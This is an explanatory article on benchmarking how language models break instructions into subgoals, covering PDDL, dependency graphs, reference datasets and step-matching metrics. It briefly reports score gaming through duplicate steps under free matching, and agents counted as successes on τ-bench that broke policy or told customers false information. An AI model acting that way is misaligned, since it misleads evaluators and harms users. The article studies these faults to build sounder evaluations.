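# Testing how language models break instructions into subgoals

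## What breaking an instruction into subgoals involves

Task decomposition means dividing a large task into smaller ones that someone can act on. People do it when they write a recipe or a project plan. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do it when a user's request is too big for a single action. This happens most visibly in agents, which are models connected to software tools, a web browser or a robot. *PLANET* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of planning benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), describes the general problem. An agent starts in some state of the world and must choose, from the actions available to it, a sequence that leads to the state the user wants. The survey sorts the benchmarks into seven groups, including household robots, web browsing, scheduling and games. One group, everyday task planning, is mostly about decomposition.

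### The terms, with a cup of tea

"Make a cup of tea" is an instruction: a high-level request in ordinary language that the model must break down. A reasonable answer has five parts:

- A: boil water
- B: put a tea bag in the cup
- C: pour the water into the cup
- D: wait
- E: remove the bag

A and B can come in either order, and the rest follow in sequence. Each line is a step, meaning one item in a written plan, and the steps and their order make up a decomposition. Researchers who collect decompositions need stricter rules. In *TaskLAMA*, Yuan, Kazemi and colleagues (2023) asked people to write out the steps of 1,612 everyday tasks. Each step had to start with a verb, describe exactly one action and make sense on its own, which ruled out lines like "put it on the grill".

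A subgoal is an intermediate state or result on the way to the final goal. For the step "boil water", the subgoal is that the kettle holds boiling water. A person can act on the step without reaching the subgoal, for example by switching on an empty kettle. In *Embodied Agent Interface*, a set of tests on household tasks, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ask models for subgoals in the form of states. For cleaning a stained fridge, the states are, in order, that the cloth is soaked, the agent is holding the cloth, the agent is next to the fridge, and the fridge is clean.

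A subgoal does not have to remain true at the end of the task. For example, the bag is in the cup after B and out of it again after E. Some models that Li, Zhao and colleagues tested got this wrong. When asked to state the final goal of drinking water, they included an open freezer, which is at most an intermediate state.

Two more terms concern single actions. A precondition is something that must be true before an action is possible, and an effect is a change that the action makes. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI older than language models, write both down in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A committee drew it up for a 1998 competition so that different planning programs could work on the same problems. In PDDL, step C might look like this:

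```
(:action pour-water
  :parameters (?kettle ?cup)
  :precondition (and (hot-water-in ?kettle) (bag-in ?cup))
  :effect (and (hot-water-in ?cup)
               (not (hot-water-in ?kettle))))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables, so the definition covers any kettle and any cup. Pouring is possible only when the kettle holds hot water and the cup holds a bag. Afterwards the hot water is in the cup and no longer in the kettle. The effect does not mention the bag, so the bag is still in the cup. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), an early manual of the language, sets out the rule that whatever an effect leaves out stays as it was.

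A complete PDDL problem also needs a starting state and a goal. Patrik Haslum's guide, *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, explains that the starting state lists every fact that is true at the start, and anything unlisted counts as false. If water in the kettle isn't listed, the kettle is empty. The goal is a condition on the final state. A robotics paper, *Learning Compositional Behaviors from Demonstration and Language* (2025), has a "Make Tea" domain in which the robot must put the kettle on the stove and the tea bag in the kettle. The formal goal is `(and (is-placed-on kettle stove) (is-placed-inside teabag kettle))`. In one task the kettle starts inside a cabinet. The goal doesn't include getting it out, so a decomposition has to add that part.

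A primitive action is one that the agent can carry out without breaking it down further, so which actions are primitive depends on the agent. An adult can boil water without further instructions, but a robot arm may need separate commands to grip, lift and tilt. In ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text, heating a mug with the microwave is a single action.

### A list, a graph and a tree

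The same decomposition can be written in several forms, and the form limits what an evaluator can check. The simplest form is a list, but a list fixes the order of every step, even when the order doesn't matter. An evaluator whose only reference answer is the list A, B, C, D, E would mark down someone who started with the tea bag.

A dependency graph avoids this. It joins steps by arrows that show which must come before which, and leaves the rest free:

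```
A boil water ────┐
                 ├──> C pour ──> D wait ──> E remove bag
B bag in cup ────┘
```

Yuan and colleagues formally define a task graph as a pair (V, E), where V is the set of steps, E is the set of arrows, and an arrow (v, w) means that v should come before w. For tea, the arrows are (A, C), (B, C), (C, D) and (D, E). The arrows can't form a cycle, and any order that follows all of them is a possible way to do the task. Of the 120 possible orders of the five tea steps, only two follow the arrows: A, B, C, D, E and B, A, C, D, E. Neither A nor B has to come before the other, so they can happen at the same time. Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, use such graphs for agents' tasks, partly because an agent finishes sooner if it runs independent steps in parallel.

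Deciding where the arrows go is less objective than the notation suggests. Ghallab and colleagues meant PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain, but the condition `(bag-in ?cup)` in the definition above is one tea-maker's habit. You can also pour the water first and add the bag afterwards. Without the condition, the bag only has to be in the cup before the waiting starts, so three orders work instead of two. An expert's decomposition contains many small choices like this one, and a model that chose differently has not necessarily made a mistake.

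The third form is a tree of several levels, in which large steps divide into smaller ones. Such trees are much older than language models. *Task Analysis* (Dix, Finlay and colleagues, 1993), a set of slides accompanying a textbook on human–computer interaction, contains one for making tea in a pot. The top level is "make a cup of tea". One of its branches is "boil water", which divides into filling the kettle, putting it on the stove, waiting for it to boil and turning off the gas. The branches show only which step belongs to which. Separate written rules give the order, such as doing the first three of these steps in sequence and then turning off the gas when the kettle boils.

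That first drawing includes a step for turning the gas off but none for turning it on. Dix and colleagues use the omission to teach a check for paired actions, and their refined tree adds the missing step. A human-written decomposition may therefore not be the correct answer. Even the number of steps can depend on judgment. *Task models*, a chapter from a later edition of the textbook, treats waiting as a separate task if the person is actively waiting, and as part of the ordering rules if the end of the delay is simply the signal for the next step. A model that writes "after four minutes, remove the bag" has arguably covered both D and E in one line.

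Dividing a task into a tree also requires deciding where to stop. According to *Exploiting Three-Dimensional Gaze Tracking for Action Recognition During Bimanual Manipulation*, Land and colleagues used four levels when they studied where people look while making tea: "make the tea", "prepare the cups", "fill the kettle" and "remove the lid". They could have added a fifth level for finger movements. In *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, Annett says the depth depends on the purpose of the analysis. An analyst who wants to know why people perform a job badly keeps dividing it until the cause is found. Dix and colleagues suggest stopping once the chance of a mistake multiplied by the severity of its consequences is small.

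For an agent, the natural floor is the primitive action. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) includes the written instructions for an ALFWorld agent that works this way. The model tags each piece of its plan either as one permitted action or as something to divide further, and it should stop dividing as soon as a piece is a single action. "Take the mug and heat it" is two actions, so it needs another split. (Hierarchical task networks, formal planning models in which given methods break tasks down until only primitive actions remain, follow the same idea.)

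### Why final success is a poor measure by itself

Many benchmarks score an agent by letting it act and checking whether it achieves the goal, such as making tea. The result depends on both the plan and its execution, so it does not show which one caused a failure or whether both were sound when the agent succeeds.

An agent can fail even with a good plan. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. The agents received plans based on experts' annotations, so they only had to turn each subgoal into clicks, typing and page visits. As judged by GPT-5-nano, the agent running on GPT-5-nano itself succeeded in 36.4% of cases, the one on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 29.2% and the one on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 17.3%. These are small, cheap models, and larger ones would presumably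 do better. All three had good plans, so the gap between them must come mostly from execution. Someone who saw only the success rates could easily have blamed the Gemini agent's planning.

Success despite a bad plan is also common. Someone making tea might pour cold water over the bag, notice, empty the cup and start again. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for similar cases in agents that call software tools. They count a call as executable if the tool is available, the inputs have the right form, the preconditions hold at that moment, and any earlier result that the call relies on exists. On 200 tasks that required several such calls, an agent built on GPT-5.4 followed its own unchecked plan. It reached the goal in 94% of runs, but every call was executable in only 47% of them. When a model checked the plan, and revised it if necessary, before the agent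 acted, the share of fully executable runs rose to 94%. Final success stayed at 94%, so that measure alone would not have shown the improvement.

The result was more extreme for Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker model. With an unchecked plan, it finished only 10 of the 200 runs without an invalid call, yet it succeeded in 148. Some invalid calls may be executor errors unrelated to the plan, but checking the plan made invalid calls much rarer, which suggests that the plan caused many of them. Checking the plan did not help as consistently on simulated airline and shop tasks. A rejected call does almost no harm in a test environment, but an agent that charges cards or edits records may do damage before it recovers.

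A correct end state can hide other faults too. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs on τ-bench, where agents handle simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes involved some violation, such as breaking company policy or giving the customer false information. The exact shares deserve some caution because GPT-5 judged the runs and was also one of the three models tested, although the team also analysed 131 cases by hand. Many of these faults concern what the agent told the customer rather than how it divided up the task.

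### Four questions to ask of a decomposition

An evaluator can ask four questions about a plan besides whether the tea arrived. A plan may do well on some and badly on others, as the tea examples in the middle column show.

| Question | A tea plan that fails on it | Kind of test that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Are the right steps there? | B, C, D, E: nobody boils the water | Pair the model's steps with an expert's and count the missing and surplus ones |
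| Are they in a workable order? | A, C, D, B, E: the bag goes in after the wait | Compare the order with a dependency graph |
| Are they at a useful level of detail? | "Get everything ready, then make the tea" | Compare how finely the model and the expert divide the task, and see which version an agent carries out better |
| Do they reach the goal when carried out? | A to E, with no water in the kettle | Run the plan in a simulator; if that is impossible, have a judge look for critical failures |

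A critical failure is an error in a written plan serious enough to prevent the task from succeeding.

Steps and order need separate scores because models can be good at one and bad at the other. Yuan and colleagues scored them separately in 2023 and found that the models of the time listed sensible steps but did poorly at deciding which of two steps must come first. Missing steps are harder to count when two plans differ in their level of detail. If the expert wrote "boil water" and the model wrote "fill the kettle", "switch it on" and "wait until it boils", a crude comparison would count one missing step and three surplus ones, even though the plans agree. Aghzal and colleagues therefore use one label for a human-written step that the model split into several, and another for one that it covered only in part.

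The last question has two parts. A plan is executable if every action is possible when it is due, and it achieves goal success if the final goal holds afterwards. "Boil water, put a bag in the cup" is executable but doesn't make tea, because the water is never poured. Li, Zhao and colleagues report the two parts separately, which shows whether a plan failed partway or ran to the end without reaching the goal.

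No single test covers all four questions, and different tests can give different results for the same plan. Comparing a plan with an expert's answer takes little effort, but it undervalues good plans that the expert did not think of. For example, a plan that heats a mug of water in the microwave would still make tea, but it matches the five steps poorly. Running the plan gives credit to any plan that works, but it needs a simulator that contains the right objects and actions. One of the tasks in Yuan and colleagues' collection is planning a wedding in Italy. Nobody has a simulator for that, so a person or another model has to read the plan and judge whether it would work.

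## Choosing tasks and obtaining an expert decomposition

Comparing a model's plan with an expert's requires a set of tasks and an expert plan for each, called the reference decomposition. Researchers have obtained these references in four main ways: people write them, a filter selects them from published instructions, annotators mark only the points that every route to the goal must pass through, or a model writes them from a known solution.

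### Where the tasks come from

Real requests are a better starting point than invented ones, and some teams take them from logs. *Learning to Decompose and Organize Complex Tasks* (Zhang, Jauhar and colleagues, 2021) uses entries from Wunderlist, a discontinued to-do app. It includes only entries with a verb, because one like "Harry Potter" could mean reading the book or watching the film. Each task must also have at least two steps worth tracking separately. Planning a birthday party qualifies, but throwing out the trash doesn't, because steps like opening a door and walking to the bins aren't worth tracking separately.

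The result was a dataset called MSComplexTasks. Yuan and colleagues reused its 711 tasks for TaskLAMA and added 901 popular search queries that began with "how to". To protect privacy, they dropped any query that fewer than 1,000 people had made. They also removed harmful and sensitive topics and anything that called for medical advice.

Teams also drop tasks that don't suit their method. In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) built a set of web tasks called Mind2Web-Live from Mind2Web, an older collection of recorded browsing. They left out tasks tied to particular dates and selected 780 others. Of these, 96 no longer worked on the live websites, and the team discarded another 142 because the task was ambiguous or its necessary points were hard to define. That left 542 tasks, 104 of them in the test set.

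Excluding ambiguous requests makes scoring fairer. But these requests leave the model the most to decide, and a good score on the remaining tasks is weak evidence of how it would handle them.

### Having people write the steps

For TaskLAMA, Yuan and colleagues had each annotator state an assumption before writing the steps for a task, because the steps can depend on the circumstances. Cooking a burger on a charcoal grill, for example, takes different steps from cooking it in an air fryer. The assumption was "in Italy" for planning a wedding and "from iPhone" for recovering deleted photos. Annotators could look things up online but had to use their own words. They skipped tasks they didn't know, and other annotators took those on. Together they wrote 12,118 steps for the 1,612 tasks, or about 7.5 per task.

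Other annotators then added the order of the steps. They drew each dependency graph on paper and then entered the arrows one at a time, 11,105 across all the graphs. Both groups needed three rounds of training. Early on, some step writers copied search results, and some of the people adding arrows put every step in a single line, entered only part of the graph or misunderstood what a dependency was. These mistakes suggest that even people don't naturally distinguish a step that usually comes next from one that has to.

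This method is slow. Yuan and colleagues report that in the final round, writing the steps took an average of 892 seconds per task, and adding arrows to show their order took another 1,138 seconds. That is about 34 minutes per task, so 1,612 tasks at that pace would take roughly 900 hours, not counting the training.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their references. Each has only one level of detail, and none can branch. For example, a plan for getting a real estate licence in Texas can't include separate steps for someone who fails an exam.

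### Filtering published instructions

Using the millions of instructions already on the web saves most of the writing. Zhang and colleagues took the ten most-clicked pages for each task, extracted headings and list items, and grouped lines that meant the same thing. They kept a group only if its lines came from more than one page. Three crowd workers then decided by majority vote which lines were real sub-tasks and which of those had to come before others.

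Agreement between websites was a weak substitute for expertise. Yuan and colleagues found "Pin this to Pinterest" among the dataset's steps for painting a front door. A line like that appears on many sites, so requiring two sources would not remove it. The steps for fixing a garage door included both "Close the door" and "Close the garage door", and one step for writing a job description was "Use bullet points", which is advice rather than a step. Zhang and colleagues wanted data for training a program to summarise messy web pages, and some noise may not have mattered much for that. Noise does matter in a reference, because a model would lose marks for leaving out an irrelevant step.

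Edited instructions are cleaner. For *STEPBENCH*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,637 articles from the how-to website wikiHow. One article often describes several methods, and counting each method separately gave 10,305 candidates. GPT-4.1 kept the 6,944 that it judged to be real tasks, with a specific objective and steps in order, rather than collections of tips. It then deleted steps that weren't strictly necessary and rearranged any that were out of order. After this, 6,885 procedures remained, with a median of four steps.

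The team had people check both stages, using 200 cases and three annotators for each:

| Stage | Result | Agreement among the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a real task? | The majority agreed with 82.0% of GPT-4.1's decisions | 84.5–87.0% |
| Are the edited steps right? | The majority judged 81.5% of the procedures correct | 84.5–89.5% |

On the first check, GPT-4.1 agreed with people almost as often as they agreed with each other, so many of the disputed cases were probably borderline. The second result is more worrying because, if the sample is representative, about 1,270 of the 6,885 references have a step missing, a step too many or a step in the wrong place. The annotators also compared the edited steps with the original article without carrying out the procedure, so the check could not reveal errors already in the article.

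### Marking only the necessary points

A complete list of steps commits the evaluator to one way of doing the task. Pan and colleagues avoid this by recording only "key nodes", the points every route has to pass through. One of their tasks is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. A person can start from the site's home page or from a search engine, and can filter by genre before or after sorting by popularity. Every route has to reach the page of upcoming films, apply the genre filter and sort the list, so those are the three key nodes.

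Annotators recorded themselves doing each task in a browser and then marked the key nodes in the recording. Across the 542 tasks, they recorded 4,550 steps and marked 2,439 key nodes, so the reference does not specify roughly half of the steps. Where possible, they defined a key node by the web address the agent should reach rather than the button it should click, because a new page layout is less likely to change the address. An evaluator needs the earlier key nodes as well as the last one, because reaching the last one was enough to show that the task was complete in only 46 of the 104 test tasks.

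The main drawback of this method is the later upkeep. The 96 expired tasks, 12% of the 780, had stopped working within about a year of Mind2Web's release. Pan and colleagues replay their recordings regularly to find broken ones. They repaired 18 tasks in three months, and each repair took about half as much human work as the original annotation.

Key nodes are also formatted for software rather than for people. To get readable plans for the 104 test tasks, Aghzal and colleagues had GPT-5-nano turn the key nodes into sentences, then checked every plan by hand. The content was mostly right, but they corrected steps that read like marking criteria, left out part of a requirement, or gave a direct link instead of a subgoal. The finished plans have steps such as "Add the highest rated activity to your wish list."

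Converting the key nodes into a written plan makes the reference stricter, because a model can pass every key node and still differ from the plan in order, wording and level of detail.

### Having a model write the reference

A model can write references far faster than people can, but it may make the same mistakes as the models under test. For WorFBench, their benchmark of agent workflows, Qiao and colleagues reduced this risk by giving GPT-4 solutions already known to work. For the tool-use tasks, for example, earlier datasets supplied the correct sequence of function calls. GPT-4 worked out a reason for each call, the call was run to see what it returned, and GPT-4 then described that part of the task as a step. Once the steps were written, GPT-4 added the arrows between them. Mathematics problems and wikiHow articles already came with written plans, so the team reused those steps and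 needed GPT-4 only for the arrows.

The team then applied two automatic filters. One checked whether each step in the tool-use tasks described the right action. The team searched the available functions using the step's text as the query, and dropped the task if the search returned a different function from the one in the known solution. This removed 15.36% of the data.

The other filter, which removed 29.77%, tested whether the arrows agreed with the order of the list. Suppose GPT-4 listed the five tea steps as A, B, C, D, E. The filter rebuilds the order from the arrows, always taking the earliest listed step whose prerequisites have all been placed. With the correct arrows, this gives A, B, C, D, E again. If GPT-4 had mistakenly drawn an arrow from D (wait) to C (pour), D would have to come before C, so the rebuilt order would differ from the list and the filter would remove the task.

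The filter catches only arrows that point backwards. If GPT-4 had left out the arrow from A to C, which requires the water to boil before anyone pours it, the rebuilt order would still be A, B, C, D, E. A needless arrow from A to B would also pass. Five volunteers who work on language processing had to find such errors. They divided the test set between them and discarded items with illogical order, unsuitable detail or a badly formed task.

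Even a correct reference may favour models that resemble its author. If GPT-4 wrote the reference and tends to use broad steps, a model that does the same will match it, while one that divides the task more finely may score lower for an equally good plan. Models from the same company, or models trained on another model's output, are likely to share such tendencies.

WorFBench's scores don't show how large the effect is. GPT-4 scored only 67.32 out of 100 for its ordered steps when it had to plan without the known solutions, so having written the references did not guarantee it a high score. GPT-3.5 beat the generally stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the tool-use tasks but lost to it on household and other simulated tasks, even though GPT-4 had written the reference steps for both groups. A cleaner test would be to have models from two companies write references for the same tasks and see whether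 the ranking changes.

### Who counts as an expert

These studies use the word "expert" for very different people. wikiHow's experts come closest to the ordinary meaning. Rahmani and colleagues report that 96.1% of the articles behind the final StepBench set have a co-author with credentials in the subject. But wikiHow's staff had physically tried the instructions in only 59 of the 2,920 articles. GPT-4.1 also edited the steps afterwards, so the reference isn't exactly what the expert wrote.

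The annotators for Mind2Web-Live were several of the paper's authors and five senior computer science undergraduates. Aghzal and colleagues call their annotations expert, and for these tasks that seems fair. Someone who sets a home store on a shop's website has shown that their route works, and more academic training wouldn't improve it. A student's plan for a wedding in Italy would deserve less trust, because the student has probably never organised one and can't quickly test the plan.

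A good reference decomposition requires both knowledge of the task and skill in annotation, which may mean pairing a practitioner with a trained annotator. TaskLAMA's annotators were well trained in the format, but their knowledge of a task could come from an online search. An experienced wedding planner knows the task but might write "sort out the paperwork" as a single step, because the details have become automatic.

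### When several plans are valid

Scoring against a single reference will undervalue a different plan that works, like the microwave tea, however carefully an expert writes the reference. Each of the methods above addresses part of this problem.

Stating an assumption rules out some of the alternatives, but only if the model receives the assumption too. Yuan and colleagues found that a model's steps matched the references better on every measure when it did. Even when the assumption is that a wedding will be in Italy, there are still many ways to plan it. A dependency graph allows different orders of the same steps, but not different steps. Key nodes allow both, as long as the task has points that every successful plan must reach. For making tea, about the only such points are heating the water and combining it with the tea, and checking for these reveals little about whether a model has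 planned well.

The most direct remedy is to collect more than one reference. Rahmani and colleagues say that additional references could cover more valid alternatives. Their source, wikiHow, may already contain some, since its articles often give several methods, although not all of these have the same goal.

Having more than one reference plan also helps the evaluator interpret the scores. Suppose two experts plan the same task independently, and each plan matches only 70% of the other. A model that matches 70% of either plan is then doing as well as a second expert. With only one reference, the same score would look like a failure on 30% of the steps.

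### Duplicates and contamination

A model can do well on a test from memory if it was trained on the same or similar tasks. Yuan and colleagues found that 34% of the test tasks in MSComplexTasks had a counterpart in the training set. For 21%, the counterpart was a near duplicate, such as "build a wood privacy fence" for "build a wooden privacy fence", and for the other 13% it was a closely related task that might share several steps. To avoid this overlap in TaskLAMA, they sorted its 1,612 tasks into 621 groups by similarity and put each whole group into the training, validation or test set.

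Splitting a dataset carefully doesn't help if the answers were in a language model's pretraining data. wikiHow articles are an obvious risk because they are public and popular. The median article behind StepBench has had almost 245,000 views. Yuan and colleagues give this risk as a reason for having people write new steps instead of taking them from websites. That protection fades once a dataset is public. TaskLAMA has been available to download since 2023, so models trained later may well have been trained on it.

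Rahmani and colleagues therefore built a second, smaller set of 214 procedures from 94 wikiHow articles that first appeared in 2026. The articles appeared after the release of 11 of the 12 models tested, but the researchers could not establish this for the twelfth, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model does much worse on the new procedures, it may have memorised the old ones.

The new set covers 27 of the original 81 categories and has shorter goal descriptions, and the team built it with a slightly different process. Any of these differences could change the scores, and Rahmani and colleagues say that a lower score on the new set would not prove memorisation. A similar score wouldn't rule it out either, because a model tested on a 2026 article about changing a tyre may have read many older descriptions of how to do it.

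### A procedure for building a reference set

1. Decide which requests the results should apply to, and draw tasks from real ones. Keep a list of every task you drop and the reason.
2. Put the circumstances into the instruction itself, such as the place, the equipment and the software version, so that the expert and the model plan for the same situation.
3. Ask two people who have done the task to write the steps independently, after agreeing on a level of detail. If a model writes the first draft, choose one from a family that you won't be testing.
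4. Have someone else draw the arrows. For each arrow, ask what would go wrong if the two steps changed places, and remove it if the answer is "nothing".
5. Compare the two plans. Merge them if they differ only in wording, and keep both if they are different routes. Record how well they match, as a standard for the models' scores.
6. Carry out the plans where you can. For the rest, have at least three people check a random sample, and publish the share they reject.
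7. Group similar tasks before splitting the set, and keep some test tasks private or write them after the models' release. Recheck any task that depends on a website, a price or a law before each new round of testing.

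## Matching the model's steps to the expert's

Suppose an expert writes "boil water" and a model writes "heat the kettle until it bubbles". The two steps have no words in common, but anyone making tea would treat them as the same. To score plans automatically, a program needs a measure of how similar two steps are and a rule for deciding which steps to pair. Yuan and colleagues found that an older pairing rule let a model raise its score by repeating itself.

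### Similarity between two steps

A sentence encoder turns a sentence into an embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, introduced the encoder that TaskLAMA uses, which gives every sentence 512 numbers. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

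```
cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)
```

Here u · v means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results, and |u| is the length of u. If embeddings had only two numbers, "boil water" might be at (3, 4), "heat the kettle until it bubbles" at (4, 3) and "put a tea bag in the cup" at (4, −3). Each has length 5, so the similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 between the first two and (12 − 12) / 25 = 0 between the first and third.

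Cer and colleagues compared their encoder's scores with people's ratings of how similar two sentences are. On a test set of 1,379 pairs, the correlation was 0.72 for a fast version of the encoder and 0.78 for a slower one, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These correlations are probably high enough for an average over hundreds of plans, but the score for any one pair of steps can be very inaccurate.

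The errors also follow a pattern, because embeddings respond strongly to wording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, changed "withhold" to "administer" in an instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.96. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) makes similar changes to a long sentence about research grants. Adding the harmless words "very well" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, and negating the sentence gave 0.98.

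Some encoders do better than this. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept just as much of the original wording, the best two encoders scored the paraphrase higher about 79–90% of the time. That test had only ten pairs of each kind.

Models presumably don't often write the exact opposite of a correct step, so naming the wrong object may be a more common error. *Multi-Agent Planning Using Visual Language Models* (2024) includes a small test of this using PG2S, a similarity score for whole plans. Replacing "kitchen" with "bathroom" and "tomato" with "bottle" cut a plan's score from 50% to 25%, so the plan kept half its score despite having the wrong object and the wrong room.

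### Precision, recall, F1 and F2

It is easiest to start with steps that either match or don't. Precision is the share of the model's steps that match a reference step, so surplus steps lower it. Recall is the share of the reference steps that the model covered, so missing steps lower it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula for combining precision P and recall R into one number:

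```
F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)
```

Setting β to 1 gives F1, which weights the two equally. Setting it to 2 gives F2, which treats recall as twice as important. The choice can change which plan wins, as two tea plans show:

| Plan | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D, E (nobody boils the water) | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| A to E, plus three steps the expert didn't list | 5/8 = 0.63 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

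F1 gives a higher score to the plan that makes cold tea. Yuan and colleagues report both scores and suggest that recall may be the more informative of the two, because an extra step is sometimes a useful detail that the expert left out.

Embeddings allow partial matches, so a pair with a similarity of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a match. Precision is the total similarity of the matched pairs divided by the number of model steps, and recall is the same total divided by the number of reference steps.

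### The duplicate-step flaw

For precision, the older formula matched each model step to the most similar reference step, even if another model step was already matched to it. For recall, it matched each reference step to the most similar model step, again allowing repeats.

Yuan and colleagues show the problem with a small example. The reference and the model's plan each have two steps. One model step resembles one reference step, with a similarity of 0.6, and every other pair scores 0. Precision and recall are both (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3. If the model adds a near copy of its matching step that also scores 0.6, precision rises to 0.4, although the plan contains nothing new.

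| Model's plan | Free matching | One-to-one matching |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps | Precision 0.6/2 = 0.3, recall 0.3 | Precision 0.6/2 = 0.3, recall 0.3 |
| The same two and a duplicate | Precision 1.2/3 = 0.4, recall 0.3 | Precision 0.6/3 = 0.2, recall 0.3 |

More copies make the problem worse. With ten copies of the good step, free matching gives a precision of 6/11 (about 0.55) for a plan that still misses half of the reference. This also happened in practice when Yuan and colleagues merged several of a model's lists for the same task without removing duplicates, and both precision and recall went up.

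They solve this with one-to-one matching, in which each step belongs to at most one pair. An unmatched step gets no credit but still counts in the total number of steps, so the duplicate lowers precision to 0.2, and ten copies would lower it to about 0.05.

The program still has to choose the pairs, and taking the most similar pair first can go wrong. Suppose two of the model's tea steps have these similarities to the expert's:

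| | "Boil water" | "Pour the water into the cup" |
|---|---|---|
| "Pour in the boiled water" | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| "Switch on the kettle" | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The highest number is 0.8, but using that pair leaves "switch on the kettle" to be paired with the pouring step, for a total of 0.9. The other pairing makes more sense and totals 1.3. For two five-step plans, there are 120 ways to pair every step. Hungarian matching, a method from 1955, finds the pairing with the highest total without trying them all.

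Designers of newer measures have run into the same problem. Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026) extended PG2S to test household plans in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*. Among other changes, they penalized extra steps and made the score depend on the order of the steps.

### When one step corresponds to two

One-to-one matching is too strict when the model and the expert divide a task differently. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the reference has "add salt and pepper" and the model writes "add salt" and "add pepper". Suppose each has a similarity of 0.8 to the reference step. Only one of them can be matched to it, so precision is 0.8/2 = 0.4, even though the model left nothing out and added nothing.

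Yuan and colleagues therefore also report a relaxed version of Hungarian matching that lets one step match two. Both seasoning steps now count as matches, and precision rises to 0.8. They set the limit at two because they rarely saw a step that corresponded to more. A model that splits "boil water" into filling the kettle, switching it on and waiting would still have one unmatched step.

The relaxed version partly reopens the old loophole. In the duplicate example, the good step and its copy could both match the same reference step, which would bring precision back up to 0.4. The program cannot easily distinguish a step the model split in two from one it wrote twice. This may have affected TaskLAMA's results. Relaxing the rule raised precision from 41.9 to 49.9 for a single list from the model, and by twice as much, from 28.0 to 44.0, for several merged lists. Yuan and colleagues had removed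 near duplicates from the merged lists, but some may have remained.

Similarity scoring can also miss a match when one step implies another without resembling it. "Pour boiling water into the cup" implies that someone has boiled the water, but a reference step about filling and heating the kettle might look different. Yuan and colleagues suggest replacing similarity with an entailment model, which classifies whether one sentence follows from another. Frias tried one for a related job, checking whether a reworded instruction still meant the same thing. It scored 0.83 on one set of examples but only 0.53 on a separately written set, where 0.5 is chance. Both sets were small, so entailment may still work for plans, but an evaluator should test it on tasks from more than one source.

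### TaskLAMA's results

Yuan and colleagues tested PaLM 62B, a Google model from 2022, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. Because the experiments were expensive, they ran each one only once. In the basic version, the model saw ten tasks with their steps and then listed the steps for a new one. A tuned version replaced the ten written examples with a block of numbers learned from the training tasks. They also tried merging several lists and using a second model to choose the best one.

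For comparison, they built baselines without a language model. One took its steps from search queries that people often made in the same session as a query about the task. Another repeated the name of the task, so every step in its plan for a wedding would be "plan a wedding".

These are some of the scores with one-to-one matching, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
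|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the task name | 38.7 | 32.2 | 34.6 | 33.0 |
| Related search queries | 36.1 | 34.9 | 34.8 | 34.7 |
| PaLM, ten examples | 41.9 | 40.9 | 40.1 | 40.3 |
| PaLM, ten examples, merged lists | 28.0 | 51.0 | 35.3 | 42.8 |
| PaLM, tuned | 47.8 | 41.9 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| PaLM, tuned, best of several lists | 46.6 | 43.2 | 43.8 | 43.2 |
| PaLM, tuned, merged lists | 32.9 | 52.8 | 39.6 | 46.2 |

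Most of the PaLM versions have an F1 between 40 and 44, against about 35 for the baselines. The exceptions are the merged lists, which contain more of the expert's steps but also many others. As a result, the untuned merged lists score barely higher on F1 than repeating the task name. On F2 they score well above it, and above a single list. The merged version might suit someone who wants a checklist to prune, but probably not someone whose agent will carry out every step.

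Yuan and colleagues report that the basic model beat the best baseline by 15% to 280%, depending on the measure. The 15% is the rise in F1 from 34.8 to 40.1. The 280% is the rise in F2 from 2.5 to 9.5 on Rouge-2, which joins all the steps into one text and counts the two-word sequences that text shares with the reference. In points, the gains are much closer, at 5.3 and 7.0. The 280% is so large mainly because the baseline was close to zero.

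One example suggests why the model's steps matched the expert's more closely when it also received the expert's assumption. The task was to clean a mattress, and the assumption was that the person would use baking soda. Without the assumption, PaLM suggested wiping the mattress with a cloth dampened with vinegar. With it, the model wrote steps for mixing baking soda with water, applying the mixture, letting it dry and vacuuming. This shows the model could adapt its plan to the circumstances. But the vinegar plan wasn't necessarily a bad answer to "clean a mattress", so part of the gain came from telling the model which method the expert had in mind.

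### What such a narrow range can show

Repeating "plan a wedding" is useless as a plan, yet this method scored 34.6. One-to-one matching stops the copies from sharing one reference step, but each copy can still pair with a different step, and almost any step in planning a wedding is somewhat similar to the words "plan a wedding". In practice, the scale therefore starts at about 35 rather than 0.

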